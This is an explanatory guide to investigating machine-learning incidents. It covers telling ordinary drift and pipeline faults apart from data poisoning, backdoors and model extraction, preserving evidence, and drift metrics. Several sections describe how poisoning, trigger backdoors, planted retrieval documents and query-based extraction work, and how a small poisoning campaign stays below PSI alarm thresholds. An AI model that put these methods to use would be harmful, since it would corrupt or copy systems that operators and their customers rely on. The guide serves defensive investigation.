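# Telling data poisoning and model extraction from ordinary drift in an AI incident, and when to involve the security team

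## What drift, data poisoning and model extraction are, and what each changes

Machine-learning models learn from past examples and apply what they learned to new cases. A model's behaviour after release depends on those examples, the software around it and what people send it, so it can change for several reasons. Drift happens when the world changes and the examples no longer match it. Data poisoning happens when someone deliberately alters the data to change the model's behaviour. In model extraction, someone copies the model's abilities by asking it a great many questions and keeping the answers, which normally leaves the model itself unchanged. Drift calls for maintenance, while poisoning and extraction are attacks. An organisation that confuses them may retrain its model on an attacker's data, or have its security team (the staff who detect and respond to cyberattacks) search for an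 intruder when the cause is Christmas shopping.

Suppose a payments company uses a model to score card transactions for fraud and sells the scores to online shops through an API, an interface that other companies' software can call. The company's monitor, a program that compares recent inputs and predictions with those of a reference period, raises an alert. Transactions look different from last month's, and the estimated error rate has risen. The error rate is only an estimate because cardholders report fraud days or weeks after it happens. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this gap the blind period. Until the reports arrive, the company has to rely on substitutes such as the model's own confidence.

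At least five explanations fit the alert. Shoppers may be buying different things, or criminals may have taken up a new scheme. A software update may have garbled a field. Someone may have tampered with the model's training records. Or a client of the scoring service may be sending invented transactions to copy the model.

### Drift: the world changes

Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. The change is not aimed at the system. For a fraud detection model, let X be the transaction details it receives (amount, shop, country, hour) and Y the correct answer, fraud or genuine. P(X) is the distribution of inputs, or how common each kind of transaction is. P(Y|X), "the probability of Y given X", is the relation between inputs and answers, here the share of each kind of transaction that turns out to be fraud.

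In data drift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, large gift-card purchases might rise from 2% of transactions to 6% in December, while the share of them that is fraudulent stays at 5%. In concept drift, P(Y|X) changes. Gift-card purchases might stay at 2% of transactions, but the fraudulent share rises from 5% to 40% because criminals have discovered a way to cash the cards quickly. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (Michel, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes data drift as a change in how often existing behaviours occur, and concept drift as a redefinition of the behaviours themselves.

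Data drift can raise the error rate even though the relation holds. The model may always have been poor at judging gift cards, and it now receives three times as many. The overall fraud rate, P(Y), does not separate the two cases either, because it rises in both. If 0.1% of all other transactions are fraudulent, the December shift raises the overall rate from about 0.2% to 0.4%, and the criminals' new method raises it to 0.9%. Some authors treat a change in P(Y) as a separate type of drift, called label drift or prior probability shift. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, notes that it rarely occurs alone.

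Concept drift is the harder of the two to notice. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) points out that a change in the target can lower accuracy without altering the inputs. Solozobov tested this by injecting artificial drift into a public dataset of about 590,000 transactions and hiding the labels for 30 to 180 days. His combined label-free indicators caught the drift in every window when the inputs had changed, but missed it when only P(Y|X) had changed. This is a single-author preprint with simulated drift, but the negative result does not depend on his method, because a monitor that watches only inputs cannot detect a change that leaves them looking the same. Pure concept drift would therefore not explain the half of the payments company's alert that concerns changed transactions.

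### Pipeline faults: the machinery changes

A pipeline fault is an unintended error in data collection, labelling, software, configuration or hardware that changes a system's behaviour. If another team starts sending amounts in cents instead of euros, every purchase amount reaching the fraud model is a hundred times too large. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies, counts a similar switch from miles to kilometres as a cause of data drift. That is statistically correct, because the model's inputs do change, but it is more useful for an investigator to keep faults separate from drift. In the cents example, customers are not shopping differently, an engineer can undo the change the same day, and retraining on the wrong amounts would build the error into the next model.

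Ordinary faults can look like attacks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded its Claude models in August and September 2025. A routing error at first sent 0.8% of requests for one model to servers with the wrong configuration. After a routine load-balancing change, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. A misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, which an outsider might have taken for tampering. A compiler bug sometimes dropped the most probable next word from consideration. Anthropic's own evaluations did not capture the degradation users were reporting.

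The speed of a change is worth noting in an investigation, but it is weak evidence of the cause. NSA's rule of thumb is that gradual change points to drift and abrupt, dramatic change points to an attacker. But the routing bug worsened abruptly with no attacker involved, and an attacker who slipped a few altered records into each round of retraining could produce a slow decline.

An AI product can get worse without any change to the model. In April 2026 Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code, its programming assistant, to three product changes that together "looked like broad, inconsistent degradation". One was an added instruction to write less. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reported that the changes did not affect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

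### Poisoning and extraction: someone acts on purpose

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary inserts or modifies part of the training data. A criminal ring might poison the fraud model by opening accounts and making hundreds of small purchases in the same pattern it plans to use later. If nobody disputes them, the company records them as genuine, and the next version of the model learns that the pattern is safe. NIST calls an attack like this, in which the attacker has no control over the labels, "clean-label" poisoning.

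A wider definition of poisoning also includes data that a model looks up while answering. Many chatbots search a collection of documents before they reply, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation, and an attacker who plants a false document there changes the replies without changing the model. Both forms of poisoning are deliberate, but the altered data may be identical to the result of a careless mistake, so investigators can seldom establish intent from the data alone.

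A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, gives the example of a secret phrase that makes a model classify harmful content as safe. NIST explains that backdoor poisoning requires access to both the training data and the model's later input, because the attacker inserts the trigger into each.

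Model extraction means copying a model's abilities or parameters by querying it and using the answers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the attacker queries the target model and trains a substitute model on the queries and answers. The attacker uses earlier answers to choose later queries, so fewer are needed. Many queries probe the decision boundary, where the model's output changes from genuine to fraud. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it is a legitimate and common method. It becomes extraction when it is done without permission.

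Model extraction could trigger both parts of the payments company's alert. The attacker's invented transactions shift the distribution of inputs. They may also raise the estimated error rate, because one common open-source estimator calculates accuracy from the model's predicted probabilities. Queries near the decision boundary get middling probabilities, which the estimator would treat as likely mistakes even if every real customer had received the right answer.

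### Where each cause enters, and where it leaves traces

Five steps describe the life cycle of a machine-learning system in enough detail for an investigator: data collection, training, deployment, logging and retraining. Naveed and colleagues divide the cycle into development and operations, while the NSA uses six stages.

During collection, the company gathers transactions and their labels. Poisoned records can enter at this step, and so can wrong units and careless labels. Data from the open web is especially exposed. The NSA warns that anyone can buy an expired web domain that a public dataset still links to and replace its content, and that effectively poisoning some datasets costs as little as $60. The evidence from this step consists of dataset versions, records of who wrote what and when, and cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that no longer match once a file changes.

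Poisoned data takes effect during training. The useful records from this step are the data version, the settings of the training run and the test scores of the resulting model. Drift does not occur during training, because it is a change relative to what an existing model has already learned. Similarly, the NSA lists maliciously modified data as a risk from collection onwards, but drift only once a system is in use.

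At deployment, engineers put the model into service and it begins to receive live inputs. Drift, configuration faults and extraction queries arise at this stage. Deployment records and configuration histories show which versions were running at a given time and what share of the traffic each handled.

Almost all the evidence of extraction is in the logs of requests and answers. CoSAI recommends recording the time, the identity of the user or machine, the text of the request and of the answer, the model version, the amount of text processed, any documents retrieved and a session identifier. Without the identity field, an investigator can see that odd questions arrived but not that they all came from one client. Privacy controls can also hinder an investigation. Anthropic reported that its own controls, which limit when engineers may look at users' conversations, made its bugs harder to find.

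Retraining adds logged traffic, joined to labels that have since arrived, to the next training set. CoSAI therefore advises operators to track which user inputs end up in training data. An input that did no harm when it arrived can alter the model a month later. The ring's undisputed purchases get into the fraud model's training data this way, and invented transactions from someone copying the model could too if nobody filtered them out.

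### Why the three do not form a scale of severity

Drift, data poisoning and model extraction change different things, so they are not simply mild, serious and worst. Drift is a change in the world while the model stays the same. Poisoning of training data changes the model and may happen without any change in the world, so running the old and new models on both old and new data can help distinguish poisoning from drift. Extraction changes who queries the model and what they ask, but not the model or the world.

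Drift and poisoning can also produce the same loss of accuracy. *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) reports an experiment on insurance claims in which poisoning cut a fraud model's accuracy from 97.2% to 74.5% and the share of frauds it caught from 88% to 47%. An operator who saw only the lower figures, and didn't know the model had been poisoned, could just as well suspect concept drift.

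A drift alarm alone does not show whether the cause is poisoning or ordinary drift. *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of poisoning attacks on models for networks of connected devices, ran the EDDM drift detector on the stream of predictions. Some alarms coincided with poisoning, but they were a small share of the total, and the paper warns against treating detected drift as proof of an attack. This result covers only one detector in one setting. Still, CoSAI lists both data poisoning and concept drift among the threats that drift monitoring may reveal, so an alarm is a reason to investigate both.

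A backdoor may not measurably reduce a model's accuracy. If the trigger never appears in the test examples, the model can score as well as a clean one and still do what the attacker wants when the trigger arrives. The size of the change on a dashboard therefore doesn't show how much damage the backdoor has done. Extraction can also be harmful without changing any accuracy figure, because the harm comes from a competitor or criminal having a copy of the model.

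### Two neighbouring attacks

Extraction through the query interface differs from theft of the weight files. A thief who breaks into a storage server takes the model itself and may never query it. The evidence is then in access records and network traffic, not in the query logs. CoSAI puts both attacks under one heading, "Model Theft/Extraction". NIST treats extraction as an attack on machine learning and leaves attacks on the platform that hosts a model to ordinary cybersecurity. NIST's division is closer to how an investigation has to divide the work.

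Poisoning differs from a hostile input that affects only one answer. For predictive models, NIST calls such an attack evasion, in which the attacker modifies an input so that an already trained model gets it wrong. Tape on a speed-limit sign can make a car's software misread the number, but the software will read the next sign correctly. A practical test is whether the behaviour persists once the input has gone. A planted document can distort every reply that draws on it until someone removes it, so its effect isn't limited to one answer.

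Fraud is hard to classify as either drift or an attack. Criminals who switch to a more profitable scheme cause concept drift, while those who design a transaction to get past a particular model are practising evasion. Michel and colleagues describe drift in the detection of network attacks as "partly adversarial", and the same is true of payments. The operator may never learn which occurred. The main question for the investigation is whether anyone also reached the data the model learns from.

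| Cause | What changes | First visible sign | Record that can confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data drift | The mix of inputs, P(X) | Input statistics move away from the reference period | Input logs, together with an outside event that explains the shift |
| Concept drift | The relation P(Y\|X) | More errors once labels arrive; inputs may look normal | Independently checked labels for recent cases |
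| Pipeline fault | Data handling, software, configuration or hardware | Patchy errors, often in one field, server or version | Change history, and recovery after a rollback |
| Data poisoning | Training data and then the model, or the documents it retrieves | Lower accuracy after a data update, or no sign | Dataset history: who altered which records, and when |
| Backdoor | The response to one trigger | Usually none until the trigger appears | Training records that contain the trigger, and a test that reproduces the behaviour |
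| Model extraction | Who asks what | Unusual volume or pattern of queries | Query logs with account identities |
| Theft of weight files | Who holds a copy | None in the model's answers | Storage and network access logs |
| Hostile input | A single answer | A wrong answer to an odd input | The stored input and answer |

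## Preserving evidence in the first hours

Teams usually respond to drift by retraining the model on recent data. If the cause is poisoning, retraining can make the problem worse, because the newest records are the most likely to contain more of the attacker's material. Retraining also replaces the model that investigators need to examine.

Suppose the criminal ring made 3,000 of its small purchases over the past two months. Those purchases make up 0.025% of a training set that covers a year and 12 million transactions. If the payments company's engineers respond to the alert by retraining on only the last three months, about 3 million transactions, the share rises to 0.1% without any new activity by the ring. The new model would also have adapted to Christmas shopping, so the alert might clear and the company might close the case. Carnegie Mellon University's slides from a NIST workshop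 (2026) list data updates, retraining and incident response among the points where things can go wrong.

### The order of work

Engineers should first stop anything that deletes or overwrites records, including automatic retraining, log deletion, the clean-up of old model versions and scheduled rebuilds of any document collection the model searches. They should switch off the schedules, note the time and leave the jobs and their settings unchanged, because the settings may also be evidence.

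The model can usually stay in service while responders preserve evidence. If it is doing serious harm, guidance differs on what to do first. Microsoft's *Incident response for AI: Same fire, different fuel* advises responders to stop the harm and investigate in parallel, while CoSAI calls for forensic copies before containment. The two conflict only when a containment measure destroys evidence. Blocking a client's access leaves the evidence intact, so responders can do it immediately. Resetting a chatbot's memory or purging its conversation history, both on CoSAI's list of containment measures, erases any evidence that hasn't been copied.

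Responders next copy the evidence, starting with whatever will change or expire soonest. An inventory prepared in advance saves time. In an abstract for a NIST (2026) workshop, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services names models, training data and vector stores (databases that a chatbot searches for relevant text) among the new assets that responders have to list.

| What to copy | What the investigator can find out with it |
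|---|---|
| Query logs with requests, answers and account identities | Who sent what, and whether one client's traffic explains the changed inputs |
| Retrieval store, with the edit history of its documents | Whether a planted or altered document changed the answers |
| Prompts and configuration, including routing rules | Whether the product changed around an unchanged model |
| Deployment records | Which version handled a given request |
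| Model weights, current and previous | Whether the old and new models treat the same input differently |
| Training data versions, with labels and settings of each training run | Which records entered between two versions of the model, and who added them |
| Access records for storage and training systems | Who could have altered the data or taken the weights |
| The monitor's reference data and thresholds | Whether the alert reflects a real change or a changed baseline |

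Prompts are easy to forget because they look like ordinary text. A system prompt is the standing instruction an operator gives a chatbot before any user writes to it. In the Claude Code case, InfoQ reported that a user improved the output by working around the instruction to write less. Without the old and new prompts, an investigator could have spent days examining the model's weights.

Engineers should hash every file as they copy it, so that anyone can check later that the copy is unchanged. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from a group that sets standards for provenance records, notes that large models usually consist of many files. Each file therefore needs its own hash. These hashes cannot show whether a file was altered before it was copied. To check that, the investigator needs a hash from the day of training, and even a mismatch would not reveal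 who changed the file or why. Accounts with access to the copies should not be able to change the list of hashes, or an intruder could replace both.

CoSAI also asks responders to maintain a chain of custody, which is the record of who has held each piece of evidence, when, and what they did with it. In practice, one named person makes the copy and notes its source, time and hash. Analysts then work on a second copy and leave the first alone. The record matters if the case reaches court. Without it, the company's own investigators may also mistake changes made by an analyst's clean-up script for an attacker's edits.

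Timestamps from different systems are comparable only if the clocks agree. Suppose the labelling database runs seven minutes slow and the nightly training run reads its data at 02:00. A label changed at 02:05 will carry the time 01:58 and wrongly appear to have gone into the model. Engineers should synchronise the clocks for new records but leave old timestamps as they are. They can record each system's clock error and time zone, and apply the correction when they build the timeline.

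Responders should start a timeline the same day, listing software releases, data updates, training runs, permission changes, complaints, outside events such as holidays, and their own actions. Anthropic had trouble in 2025 because it lacked such a record. One of its three bugs began on August 5 and the others on August 25 and 26, so their effects overlapped. Complaints jumped on August 29, the same day as a load-balancing change, but Anthropic's engineers did not immediately connect the two.

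### Storing answers as the model produced them

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and picks one partly at random, so running the same request again may not reproduce the answer the user received. For this reason, CoSAI calls it essential to preserve the raw output. The operator should save the answer before any filter or formatting step alters it, together with the system prompt and settings that produced it.

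Software faults can be just as hard to reproduce. Anthropic found that one of its bugs came and went with unrelated factors, including whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Its engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, one of the models it may have affected, but rolled back the change there as a precaution. Turning off randomness in the model's word choice does not solve this. Anthropic had found in December 2024 that its software occasionally dropped the most probable word even at the setting that should always select it.

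A fraud score is easier to reproduce, since the same weights and the same input should give the same result. But the input often includes values calculated at the time of scoring, such as the number of purchases on a card in the past 24 hours. The company should store those values as the model received them, because the database used to calculate them will have changed.

### What CoSAI's forensic guidance covers

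According to the forensic section of CoSAI's framework, investigators reconstructing an incident need the prompts, parameters and answers, a log of every external function the model called, and logs from surrounding systems such as web servers and databases. The framework advises operators to set retention goals when they design the system, because storage is finite. It also warns that attackers may target the AI tools investigators use to analyse the evidence, and suggests running these tools in an isolated environment. For instance, a chatbot's query log may contain an attacker's instructions, which an AI assistant summarising the log could follow.

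CoSAI's twelve-field telemetry list includes the time, identity, text and version fields already described, as well as response time, tool calls, the model's confidence score and drift metrics. CoSAI suggests that very low confidence may be a sign of hostile influence, and that unusually high confidence on a manipulated input may reveal an evasion attempt. Both can have innocent explanations, so confidence scores are better for finding requests to examine than for deciding what happened. A companion table matches types of monitoring to threats. For example, records of model use can reveal scraping, and records of deployments and updates can reveal version tampering.

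The guidance has gaps for this investigation. It covers language models, retrieval systems and AI agents, so the payments company would have to adapt it by logging transaction fields instead of prompts and scores instead of answers. None of the guidance's twelve fields identifies a model's training data. The questions CoSAI suggests for investigators concern bypassed safeguards, altered prompts, harmful content and leaked information. Poisoning fits only under a final, general question about other manipulation, and none of the questions covers copying of the model.

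The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists configuration events to log, including changes to permissions, model versions and access keys. NIST has not settled its own advice. Raunak and Cihon (2026) said in May, in *AI Incident Management*, that NIST planned to update its incident response practices for attacks on AI, in which they include data poisoning and model theft.

### When nobody kept the log

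If the company never stored the text of requests, investigators can still use billing records and web server logs to see how many requests each client sent and when. Microsoft's (2026) investigation playbook for its Copilot assistant and Azure AI services relies on this kind of information. The investigator first establishes who used the system, when, and through which service, then looks at the files involved, and finally weighs the alerts. TechInformed reported that the audit logs behind the playbook do not hold full prompts and responses, so investigators have to look for those with separate search tools. Usage records alone can reveal an unusual client, but not whether its questions were designed to copy the model.

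If no one saved versions of the training data, engineers can try to rebuild it from backups, database transaction logs and the payment ledger. The rebuilt set shows roughly which records existed on a given date, but it does not prove that the training run read exactly those rows, and some labels may have changed since.

A missing old model is harder to replace, but the shops that bought its fraud scores may have kept those scores. Engineers can run the same transactions through the current model and compare the results. If identical inputs now get different scores, something in the company's system changed, and shoppers' habits alone cannot explain the difference.

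Missing client identities are the most damaging gap for an extraction inquiry, because nobody can tie the requests to one client. The timeline should state which records are missing and for what period, so that nobody later takes their absence as proof that nothing happened. The team should also turn on the missing log immediately, since an attack may still be under way.

### Short retention and later investigation

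Often the log is missing because the operator chose not to keep it. Microsoft explains that AI systems protect privacy by default through minimal logging, restricted retention and anonymised inputs. These defaults leave investigators with less evidence of what a user saw or how an attacker manipulated the system. In fraud detection, labels also arrive late. If the company deletes requests after 30 days and a cardholder reports fraud after 60, the request is already gone when the company learns that the score was wrong.

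Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* calls for a deliberate compromise between keeping more data and keeping less, and for a documented retention policy before any incident. One compromise is to keep usage records longer than text. Microsoft keeps Copilot audit logs for 180 days by default. It offers logs for other companies' AI applications with the same retention period, but only to customers who have enabled pay-as-you-go billing. A customer who learns of this requirement during an incident may have no earlier logs to search.

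Another option is to store less revealing text. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests masking personal data and secrets in prompts, or keeping a hash of each prompt with its time, user and model. Hashes can show that a hundred accounts sent exactly the same query, but changing one word produces a different hash, so a careful attacker would escape notice. Hashes also protect short inputs poorly, because anyone can hash guesses until one matches. Masked text is more useful for studying what a client was trying to learn.

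A third option is a legal hold, an order that exempts particular records from deletion. According to Microsoft's 2024 documentation, a hold suspends the permanent deletion of Copilot messages. Without one, an expired message typically moves to a holding folder within one to seven days, stays there for at least a day, and is permanently deleted at the next clean-up, usually within another week. A hold placed two weeks after a message expires may therefore be too late to save it. The company can pause all deletion in the first hours, then narrow the hold to the relevant accounts and dates, with a written reason and a review date, so that other data can expire as normal.

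### When the organisation rents its model

Organisations that use a model hosted by another company hold their own prompts, the answers they received, their retrieval documents and their application's configuration, and should copy these in the same order as anyone else. Only the provider holds the weights, the original training data, and the records of which server and version handled each request. CoSAI similarly makes providers responsible for securing the model and its infrastructure, and customers responsible for managing prompts and detecting incidents in their applications.

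Anthropic's routing bug shows how little a customer can work out alone. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and affected less than 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI, compared with 16% on Anthropic's own service. Follow-up requests also tended to return to the same wrong server. Two customers using the same model could therefore have had quite different experiences, and neither could have seen the routing that caused the difference.

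A customer should send the provider a written request on the first day, with account names, dates and request identifiers. It should ask the provider to:

- suspend deletion of the matching records, and say how long it normally keeps them;
- identify the exact model version and platform behind each disputed answer;
- list recent changes to the model, routing and safety filters;
- supply the sign-in and usage history of the customer's access keys, since a thief using a stolen key to copy the model would look like the customer;
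- preserve the training files and job records of any version it customised for the customer.

A provider may refuse, or may have already deleted the records, so the contract matters. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues for NIST, recommends that organisations require AI-specific contract terms and include key suppliers in incident planning, according to the National Law Review's summary. While waiting for a reply, the customer can send the model a fixed set of prompts several times a day and store every answer. This won't show how the model behaved earlier, but it gives the investigator a baseline for detecting the next change.

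## Checking for ordinary drift and pipeline faults

Once the evidence is copied, the investigator can start testing the harmless explanations, often with existing records alone. Each explanation needs supporting evidence. For example, "It's December" is a guess until someone shows that transactions moved the same way in earlier Decembers. If no harmless explanation fits, the change remains unexplained, and the team needs separate evidence before calling it an attack.

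Engineers can learn little from an alert alone. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies, gives the example of a shopping site whose model predicts which customers will leave. Visits by younger users suddenly drop. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, in which case engineers can wait. A competitor's flash sale may have changed how younger users behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or someone may have changed a data format without telling anyone, which needs a repair. The alert looks the same in all three cases, so engineers have to compare it with the campaign calendar, the pipeline's error logs and market news.

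| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside event | A dated event precedes the change, and other companies see the same shift | The change began earlier, or affects only one client |
| Season | The same fields moved by similar amounts in previous years | Fields that ignore the season moved too |
| New customer group | The change disappears when engineers leave out the new customers | Long-standing customers changed as well |
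| Software release | Only servers with the new version show the change, and a rollback removes it | Old and new versions show it equally |
| Changed data format | One field jumps at a single moment, while the source records look normal | The source records changed too |
| Labelling change | New instructions or staff started on that date, and relabelling old cases under the new rules reproduces the difference | Independently checked labels also show more errors |

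A matching date is weak evidence for an ordinary explanation, because a company that releases software every day will find a release just before any alert. The explanation should also fit where the change occurred and in which direction. Christmas shopping explains a rise in gift card purchases across many shops, but not a surge of odd amounts from a single client, which would be a reason to search the query logs for model extraction.

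A model's input data can shift even when the customers themselves have not changed. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a credit model that treats anyone with more than two credit enquiries in two months as high risk. A new lender enters the market and makes a credit enquiry on the whole population for a marketing campaign. Everyone now has an extra enquiry on file, so the model rates more people as high risk although their real risk is the same. Statistical measures of stability cannot distinguish this from a real change in the population, so the bank has to investigate the cause.

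### Measuring how far the inputs moved

The drift measure that companies use most is the population stability index (PSI). It divides cases into bins, which may be categories or ranges of values, and compares each bin's share in a reference period (expected) with its share now (actual):

PSI = sum over all bins of (actual − expected) × ln(actual ÷ expected)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A bin contributes zero if its share has not changed and a positive amount otherwise, so a rise in one bin cannot cancel a fall in another.

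Suppose the payments company sorts purchases into small, medium and large, and the shares move from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 30% and 30%. The small bin adds (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.50), or 0.022, to the PSI. The medium bin adds nothing, and the large bin adds (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20), or 0.041, so the PSI is about 0.063. By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means moderate change, and anything higher requires action. This shift therefore counts as little change and requires no response, even though a tenth of all purchases have moved from small to large.

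Ba (2026) argues in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* that these bands have no statistical justification, because the risk of error depends on the number of bins and the amount of data. Ba builds on a test by Yurdakul and Naranjo that takes both into account. With n cases in the reference period and m cases now, the investigator multiplies the PSI by nm ÷ (n + m). If nothing has changed, the result approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than there are bins. With three bins, the result exceeds 5.99 by chance only 5% of the time. With 100 purchases in each period, the PSI of 0.063 gives 3.1, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 in each period, it gives 31, which is too high for chance to be a credible explanation.

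Small batches cause many false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring in which every daily batch came from the same dataset as the reference, so there was no drift. With an alarm threshold of 0.2 and 50 records a day, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 records a day, it did so on 1.6 days on average, and with 300, on none. The simulation used only one public dataset, but small samples vary more by chance in any dataset. Before investigating an alert on a low-volume model, engineers should recalculate the drift score using data from a longer period.

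Rare categories can also distort the index. A type of shop that grows from 0.01% to 3% of transactions adds about 0.17 to the PSI by itself, while one that grows from 30% to 33% adds only 0.003. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that a single sparse bin can dominate the total and cause a false alarm. If a bin is empty in either period, the PSI is undefined. For such cases, Ba recommends the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a related measure that can be calculated with empty bins. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* notes that this measure is less sensitive to real shifts.

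For this investigation, the main weakness of PSI is that it barely responds to a small, targeted change, so a low PSI is no evidence that the data are free of tampering. If the shares move from 50%, 30% and 20% to 49.9%, 30% and 20.1%, the PSI is about 0.000007. At a million transactions a month, that is 1,000 purchases changing bin. The criminal ring's 3,000 purchases over two months would cause a shift of roughly this size. The corrected test would miss it too, since with a million transactions in each period the result is 3.5, below the 5.99 threshold. A much larger sample would detect the change, but it would also make every trivial shift statistically significant. du Pisanie and colleagues describe the same dilemma in banking, where rules of thumb are hard to justify and large samples make significance tests questionable.

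The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test doesn't need bins. For every purchase amount, it compares the share of purchases at or below that amount in the two periods and reports the largest gap. If 30% of purchases were €20 or less in October and 42% are now, and no other amount shows a wider gap, the KS statistic is 0.12. The test checks one numerical field at a time, so it can't detect that large purchases and night-time purchases now occur together if each is as common as before.

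Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records, using a function called a kernel to score how similar any two are. It then compares the average similarity of records within each period with the average similarity of records from different periods. These averages should be about equal if both periods have the same distribution. MMD can in principle detect changed combinations of fields, but it may overlook a change in one field among many. When Singh shifted only the age field in a 14-field dataset, MMD with default settings missed nearly all of the drift. The KS test caught it on up to 90% of the affected days when the shift was large.

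Every detector also needs an alarm threshold, and a stricter one produces fewer false alarms but later warnings. *KAISEN* (2026) tested a drift monitor for models that predict patients' medical risks. At one setting the monitor caught 40 of 48 artificial shifts, after about 3,000 patients on average, and raised 27 false alarms. In a smaller test, a stricter setting eliminated false alarms, but the average delay across the settings rose from 1.25 windows of data to 5.25. A degraded model would have kept scoring patients during the delay. The paper recommends no default threshold and advises operators to choose an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance and calibrate the monitor on their own data. An investigator at the payments company can at least check how often the same alarm went off in months when nothing was wrong.

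### The replay comparison

Drift measures describe the inputs. To find out whether the model changed, engineers can run a replay comparison, in which both the old and the new model score both old and new data. Suppose the payments company put a retrained model into service on 1 December. Its engineers use both models to score 1,000 checked transactions from October and 1,000 from December. Half of each set is fraudulent, because on ordinary traffic, where fraud is rare, a model that labelled every transaction genuine would be right more than 99% of the time.

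The accuracies below are invented to show the two main patterns.

| Situation | Model | October data | December data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Old | 94% | 86% |
| Drift | New | 94% | 87% |
| Fault or poisoning in retraining | Old | 94% | 93.5% |
| Fault or poisoning in retraining | New | 86% | 85.5% |

If the cause is drift, both the old and new models do worse on the December transactions because the data changed. If retraining went wrong, the old model still does well on the December transactions, but the new one does poorly even on October's because the problem came in with the new version. Each figure is based on 1,000 examples, so sampling error is about 1.5 to 2 percentage points either way. The eight-point drops are well outside that range, and the half-point differences are too small to be meaningful.

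Either a pipeline fault or poisoning can produce the second pattern. Engineers can narrow down the cause by retraining the model again and changing one thing at a time. If the new code produces a good model from the old training data, the newer data are the likely cause. If the old code produces a good model from the newer data, the new code or its settings are suspect. Engineers can't tell from accuracy figures whether bad records came from a careless script or an attacker.

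Garbled inputs can look like drift in this comparison. If amounts began arriving in cents in December, the stored December inputs contain the error, and both models will fail on them. Engineers should run the December transactions twice, once with the inputs as the model received them and once with inputs rebuilt from the payment ledger. Accuracy of 86% on the first run and 94% on the second would point to a pipeline fault. If every accuracy figure is normal but customers are still getting bad scores, the cause is probably something the replay left out, such as request routing or server configuration.

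The labels have to come from a trusted test set, which has independently checked labels and is stored where the training pipeline cannot change it. Suppose the company instead takes its December labels from the ordinary database, where a new contractor has been marking disputed gift-card purchases as genuine. The retrained model has learned from the contractor's labels, so its predictions match them and it appears to do well. The old model still classifies those purchases as fraud, and the test counts each one as an error, so its accuracy appears to fall from 94% in October to 86% in December. The engineers would diagnose drift and keep the damaged model in service.

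A model with a backdoor can pass in all four cells. Even if ten of the 1,000 test examples contained the trigger, accuracy would fall by at most one point, which is within sampling error. A result that looks like drift doesn't rule out poisoning either, since an attacker can alter data to imitate drift. The replay comparison works well for finding general damage from retraining, but investigators need other tests for narrow damage.

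### Working with delayed labels

Labels for the December transactions will be incomplete for weeks. Solozobov lists seven kinds of evidence that can stand in for them:

- changes in the model's scores
- changes in the inputs
- the model's uncertainty
- disagreement between models
- operational signals, such as complaints and manual reviews
- labels that arrive early
- approximate labels from other sources, such as alerts from card networks

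His experiment combined only the first three, and it missed concept drift when the inputs stayed the same. The other four remain untested in his framework.

Software that estimates accuracy from the model's predicted probabilities is reliable only if a score of 0.9 still means a 90% chance of fraud. Concept drift changes that relationship, and Solozobov notes that the estimates are then typically too high. A high accuracy estimate is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed.

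One form of replay comparison needs no labels. Engineers run the old and new models on the same transactions and count how often their verdicts differ. If the models disagreed on 1% of October's transactions and disagree on 6% of December's, reviewers should check the disputed cases first. This method misses any change that causes both models to make the same errors, which may happen if both were trained on the same bad data.

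Early labels are useful if the company compares periods after the same delay. Suppose the first week of November eventually led to 200 reports of fraud that the model had missed, 80 of them within two weeks. If the first week of December has led to 120 such reports after two weeks, missed fraud has probably risen by half, even though the count is still below November's final 200. The comparison fails if cardholders have started reporting faster, for example because a bank added a dispute button to its app. Frauds that people notice early may also differ from those they notice late.

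The company can shorten the wait by having staff check a sample of recent transactions. A purely random sample of 500 would contain only one or two frauds, so it makes sense to draw most of the sample from disputed cases and from scores near the decision threshold. Adding some random transactions can catch errors in cases the model scored far from the threshold. When the substitute indicators contradict each other, Solozobov recommends more manual review or a rushed check of this kind, and warns against assuming that either indicator is correct.

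### Drift confined to one group

Averages can hide a serious failure. If one shop accounts for 2% of transactions and the model's accuracy there falls from 94% to 70%, overall accuracy drops by about half a point. Changes can also offset each other. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe one attribute moving applicants towards lower predicted risk while another moves them towards higher risk. The average stays the same, so an analyst who looks only at it wrongly concludes that the population is stable.

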